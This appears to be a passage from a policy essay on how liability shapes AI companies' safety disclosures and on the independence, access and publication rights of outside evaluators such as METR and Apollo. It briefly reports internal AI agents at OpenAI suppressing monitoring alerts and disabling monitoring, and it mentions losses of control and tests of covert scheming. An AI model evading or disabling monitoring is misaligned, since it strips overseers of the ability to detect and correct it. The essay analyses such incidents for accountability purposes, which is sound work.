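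Suppose a developer has run two safety tests, and its model passed one and failed the other. Outsiders don't know whether it has run either test. They give the developer 100 points of trust for a published pass and none for a published failure. For each test it says nothing about, they give it 70 points if its reputation is strong and 30 if its reputation is weak.

| | Strong reputation | Weak reputation |
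|---|---|---|
| Publish only the pass | 100 + 70 = 170 | 100 + 30 = 130 |
| Publish both results | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Publish neither | 70 + 70 = 140 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Publish only the pass, with an expected penalty of 40 | 130 | 90 |
| Best choice without a penalty | Publish only the pass | Publish only the pass |
| Best choice with the penalty | Publish neither | Publish both |

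Without a penalty, both developers publish only the good result. A penalty leads the developer with a weak reputation to disclose everything, because it would lose too much trust by staying silent. The developer with a strong reputation publishes nothing, so outsiders know less about it than before. The example assumes that outsiders' view of silence stays fixed, but in practice they would become more suspicious as more companies went quiet, which would make silence less attractive.

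If this applies to AI, liability could lead trusted companies to stay silent and distrusted ones to disclose more. The effect also depends on whether outsiders know that a result exists. If they knew that both developers had run the tests, even the trusted one could withhold little. Lyon and Maxwell therefore saw a case for policies that encourage companies to monitor their own environmental performance.

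SB 53 partly follows this approach. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. It can't leave these out to avoid the ban on misleading statements. But it can still say less in interviews, research papers and reports of minor incidents, where the law mostly lets the developer decide what to disclose.

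The good-faith exception also gives careful companies less reason to keep quiet. In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, it lowers the expected penalty for an honest mistake more than for deliberately hiding a bad result. Critics could still reasonably see the exception, which was added in a late amendment, as a concession to the industry.

#### Signs that companies say more

California's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a count of more than 80 losses of control, which the threat of legal action probably helped the state obtain. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this was more than outside researchers had discovered. Liability seems to have produced new information, though only a total. California says OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents.

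OpenAI also kept publishing embarrassing findings after the state attorneys general wrote to it in August, which suggests it had not decided to keep quiet. In early October, it reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, after the eight states had sued, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

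Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence. It collected risks that the company might otherwise have scattered across blog posts and system cards, and included some that would never appear in an advertisement. But Anthropic was already unusually willing to discuss the dangers of AI, so it isn't clear how much of this investors learned only because of securities law.

#### Signs that companies say less

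Securities law temporarily makes companies quieter before an offering. In June, Anthropic announced its draft prospectus in a short notice, disclosing little more than that it might sell shares, hadn't set a price and wasn't yet making an offer. The rule it cited restricts what such notices can contain, to prevent companies from promoting their shares before investors can read the prospectus.

Anthropic's two safety frameworks may show a more lasting effect. A company that can be penalized for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it, which could explain why Gallagher found the one for California law thinner than the other. But the difference alone doesn't prove that this was Anthropic's reason.

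In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary pledge to pause. The timing fits the theory that liability discourages promises, but it is only slight evidence that SB 53 prompted the decision. Anthropic gave other reasons, including competition and uncertain tests, and had kept a separate framework for the law.

It is hard to measure what a company withholds because outsiders don't see the statements its lawyers remove. The clearest sign would be a company that regularly published one kind of bad news, then stopped after someone used it in court. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report and November research as evidence against the company. If OpenAI stops publishing similar reports in 2027 while its incidents continue, the lawsuit will probably have made it more secretive.

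## What makes outsiders believe a company about safety?

If the lawsuits make OpenAI more secretive, it will be asking for trust that most Americans didn't give AI companies even before 2026. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Among 1,013 AI experts whom Pew surveyed around the same time, 55% had little or no confidence in the companies.

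These answers are more than two years old, so they are a baseline from before the break-ins and lawsuits of 2026. Pew also asked about companies in general, so someone with no confidence in them might still trust Anthropic more than Meta, or think they are all honest but not competent enough. The November 2026 exit poll is newer, but it measured how much people cared about AI, not whom they believed.

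Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This is evidence against the theory that companies talk about extinction to distract the public, though legislators, who have limited time, might still be distracted.

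Hoes and Gilardi measured how headlines, not company statements, affected people's worry, so their study doesn't show whether a company gains trust by warning people. To find out, researchers could show participants the same warning from different companies, with and without an outside assessor's confirmation, then ask how much they believed it and which laws they would support.

### Warnings without a disaster

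A company can lose credibility by giving too many warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied a similar problem in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms, presumably because fewer people took shelter. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

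When an AI company warns about a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been harmless, or the company's precautions may have worked. Programmers had the same problem after they spent years repairing computers that might have misread the year 2000. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small. Tornado warnings are easier to check, because precautions don't affect whether a tornado comes and people can usually tell if one did.

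Suppose that after a company's warning, an outsider puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.43. A dangerous model would cause visible harm within a year with probability 0.8 if the company released it freely, but only 0.1 if it restricted access. A safe model never causes any. A year without visible harm should lower the outsider's estimate to 0.13 after a free release, but only to 0.40 after a restricted one. Someone who forgets about the restriction will become much too sceptical of the company's next warning.

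A company that exaggerates the danger benefits from the same uncertainty, because it can credit every year without a disaster to its own precautions. Outsiders therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on a disaster happening. Government testers provided some for Mythos Preview by measuring its hacking ability directly. A company could also say in advance what harm it expects from similar models that other developers release without restrictions, and withdraw its warning if that harm doesn't occur.

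### Paying for a competitor's accident

Outsiders may also lose trust in a careful company because of something a careless one did. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), by Michael Barnett and Andrew King, found that when one American chemical company had an accident, the share prices of others in the industry tended to fall too. After the industry set up Responsible Care, accidents did less damage to the other companies' shares.

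King's earlier work with Lenox found that members of Responsible Care cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members, so the programme may have reassured investors without making its members any cleaner. Investors could still have been right to relax, because the programme could have reduced accidents, which King and Lenox didn't measure. But if AI companies' shares or sales recover after they all join a safety programme, that doesn't show that the programme has made anyone's models safer.

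The study would be hard to repeat for AI now because Anthropic's shares started trading only in November 2026, and Google and Meta have large businesses that don't depend on their reputation for AI safety. A pollster could instead ask people about each developer by name before and after an incident at one of them. Researchers would also have to exclude companies with failures of their own, which in 2026 means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If people trusted a developer less after an incident at another company, that would be much better evidence of a shared reputation. If trust rose instead, it would suggest that people were switching to whichever company looked safest.

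An outside assessor could help with both problems, by confirming a warning before anyone gets hurt and by showing which companies are careless. But whether outsiders believe the assessor depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it can see, who controls what it publishes, and what happens when it finds something bad.

### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less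 likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of random assignment alone.

AI companies still choose their own assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It said it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

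METR relies on donations and doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't seem to need AI companies' money. But AI companies give METR free tokens and access to their models. The access would be hard to replace, because nobody can assess an unreleased model without its developer's permission. An evaluator can therefore be financially independent of a company but still have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

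OpenAI has also picked its own assessors. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. California sued the company the same day, but the agreements must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, so they weren't a response to the lawsuit itself. The commentator thezvi approved of all four choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Good choices are reassuring about this round, but OpenAI could choose less demanding assessors next time.

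The UK's AI Security Institute avoids part of this problem because taxpayers fund it and the government runs it. It still relies on developers to cooperate, since Britain has no law that makes them hand over unreleased models.

### What the assessor can see

METR's two reports of 5 November show what an outsider can learn from inside a company. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data about training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

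In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet ...". METR, which also read the private version, checked this claim in one of its own reports. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

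The public statement was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic now promises a delay under its Responsible Scaling Policy only for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Readers of the public statement could easily have thought the company was well short of that threshold.

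In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have worked this out from the public version of the report, so METR's access clearly added information. Anthropic also let METR compare the public and non-public versions and publish the result, which gives some reason to trust the company.

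The arrangement Anthropic announced in October goes further. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could matter after an incident, because companies often have their lawyers run the investigation.

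OpenAI gives its assessors access "based on what each evaluation needs", including access to models still in training, source code, monitoring systems and staff. thezvi argues that this falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI says its agreements with assessors fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, since the accord requires less than Altman pledged.

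An assessor with access like an employee's may find a problem nobody asked about, while one who sees only what a particular evaluation requires depends on someone having defined that evaluation well. METR and Redwood faced this limitation when OpenAI limited their review of the Hugging Face attack to a single week.

Outsiders with narrow access can still produce useful criticism. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Their test was harder than OpenAI's own, which replayed the Hugging Face attack.

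### Who controls what gets published?

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations later told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They had discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

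By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve the full text of reports and only redacted confidential information. Both companies' public promises had been simpler than their negotiating positions, which is another reason to judge a pledge by its detailed terms.

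Under the terms Anthropic announced a week later, the company can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information. METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work.

These terms apply to METR because Anthropic has put it in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval, but those in the lowest need Anthropic's permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, probably the subject on which a mistake could kill the most people. Anthropic has good reason to be careful about details that might help someone build a weapon, but a right to redact those details would be enough,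 and wouldn't let the company block a conclusion it disliked.

#### A conclusion without most of the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement. METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

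METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks has been twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Readers can check only part of the reasoning behind this estimate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

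That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The public data are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. Anyone who believes the rate has doubled must rely partly on METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledged that its team didn't fully agree.

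Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive. He also said they could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. His post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

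His second reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help a careless rival. It is also convenient, because the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, but an assessor who has read the redacted passages could at least say whether each one would help a competitor. METR (2025) did something similar when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance". In November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

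The redactions also mattered more than in some of METR's previous work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The November assessment was about how Anthropic makes progress, which is much closer to its trade secrets, so the difference doesn't have to mean that the company became more secretive.

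This assessment is not a fair test of the terms announced in October. McCandlish said the work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. The newer terms allow only narrowly defined redactions. If METR's first report as an embedded evaluator also has to leave out most of its best evidence, the new terms will have changed little.

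#### OpenAI's terms

Apollo says that under its agreement with OpenAI, six of its staff will spend four months inside the company, assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

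Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. If an engineer says that managers ignored an alert, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to report a problem that nobody wrote down.

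OpenAI also seems to have influenced how earlier work was presented. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions hadn't changed, which is reassuring about accuracy. But many readers judge an incident by a report's emphasis, so "editorial independence" should cover emphasis too.

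### What happens after a bad finding?

An assessor's criticism can at least change what a company tells the public. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR thought Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. It also promised another public review if the revisions affected its opinion, so Anthropic knew that readers would hear about it if the changes fell short.

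Changing a report is easier than changing a training run. METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, however worrying its findings are. After the November reports, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis and new steps to strengthen its safety practices. Amodei announced the company's delays 25 days later, but said no specific concern had prompted the training delay, so METR may not deserve the credit.

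METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, was not clearly bad news for Anthropic, since a company about to sell shares may be happy for investors to hear it. The finding that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold was a better test of METR's independence, because Anthropic had less to gain from it.

The UK institute can't block a release either. Its published results can embarrass a developer or inform another government's decision, but the developer decides what to do about its model.

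A law can make the consequences of an audit less dependent on the company. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, so a developer it covers can't end the arrangement after an unpleasant finding. But requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor independent. Factories in Gujarat were also required to have audits, and many of their auditors still reported false results. How useful an audit is depends on whether the developer can choose a lenient auditor, and on whether a regulator reads the findings and can act on them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can in the nuclear industry.

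| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK AI Security Institute | What an audit law could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government, but developers have to cooperate | A regulator could assign auditors |
| Who pays? | Donors; Anthropic supplies access and tokens | Donors in METR's case; the others' terms may differ | Taxpayers | A levy on developers could fund audits centrally |
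| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with some exclusions | What OpenAI and the assessor agree each evaluation needs | Models that developers share | A legal right to documents and staff |
| Who controls publication? | METR, except for redactions that it can dispute publicly | In Apollo's case, Apollo, except for redactions and unconfirmed staff accounts | The institute publishes its own results | A duty to publish the main findings |
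| What follows a bad finding? | Publicity; Anthropic decides what to change | Publicity; OpenAI decides what to change | Publicity; the developer decides what to change | Penalties, or no release until the developer fixes the problem |

Of the voluntary arrangements, METR's at Anthropic provides the strongest access, while the UK institute has the most independent funding. All of them have weak provisions for what happens after a bad finding.

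### Too few people, too close to the company?

Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and to miss whatever they don't have time to read.

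Six evaluators can be useful without checking everything. One METR employee had already found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents during three weeks in March. Staff who don't know which area the evaluators will examine next also have some reason to keep every area in order. This works only if the evaluators choose where to look. Krell is right that six people can't check everything, so their silence about part of Anthropic's work shouldn't reassure anyone. Krell's test, whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable, is sensible.

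Bank examiners have another advantage, which Krell doesn't mention in these comments. They work for a regulator, so a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily.

Companies also worry about what an evaluator might leak. Someone who wants a developer's secrets may find it easier to attack a small nonprofit like METR than the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a part that METR had exposed by mistake. That attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

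METR limits what each of its staff knows. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Anthropic's use of its own laptops and offices should also reduce the risk of leaks, because less information has to leave the company. The developers themselves had worse security failures in 2026, so confidentiality is a better reason to improve evaluators' security than to exclude them.

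The most difficult objection is that evaluators may become too friendly with the company or too afraid of losing access. An evaluator who shares an office with Anthropic's risk team will hear the team's reasoning every day and may come to find it more convincing than an outsider would. METR also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public learns about two leading developers.

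METR's record is some evidence against capture. It criticised Anthropic's February risk report, said an early-warning threshold might have been crossed in July, and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. A captured evaluator would have found it easier to leave this out. Since METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, its criticism carries more weight than a competitor's would. But Anthropic has so far responded to criticism by giving METR more access, and nobody knows what it would do after a finding that threatened a major release.

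More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators from retaliation by AI companies. This protection matters most for evaluators less established than METR, which has other donors and an unusually strong reputation. A new organisation that needs one developer's permission to publish has much more to lose if its first report is unfavourable.
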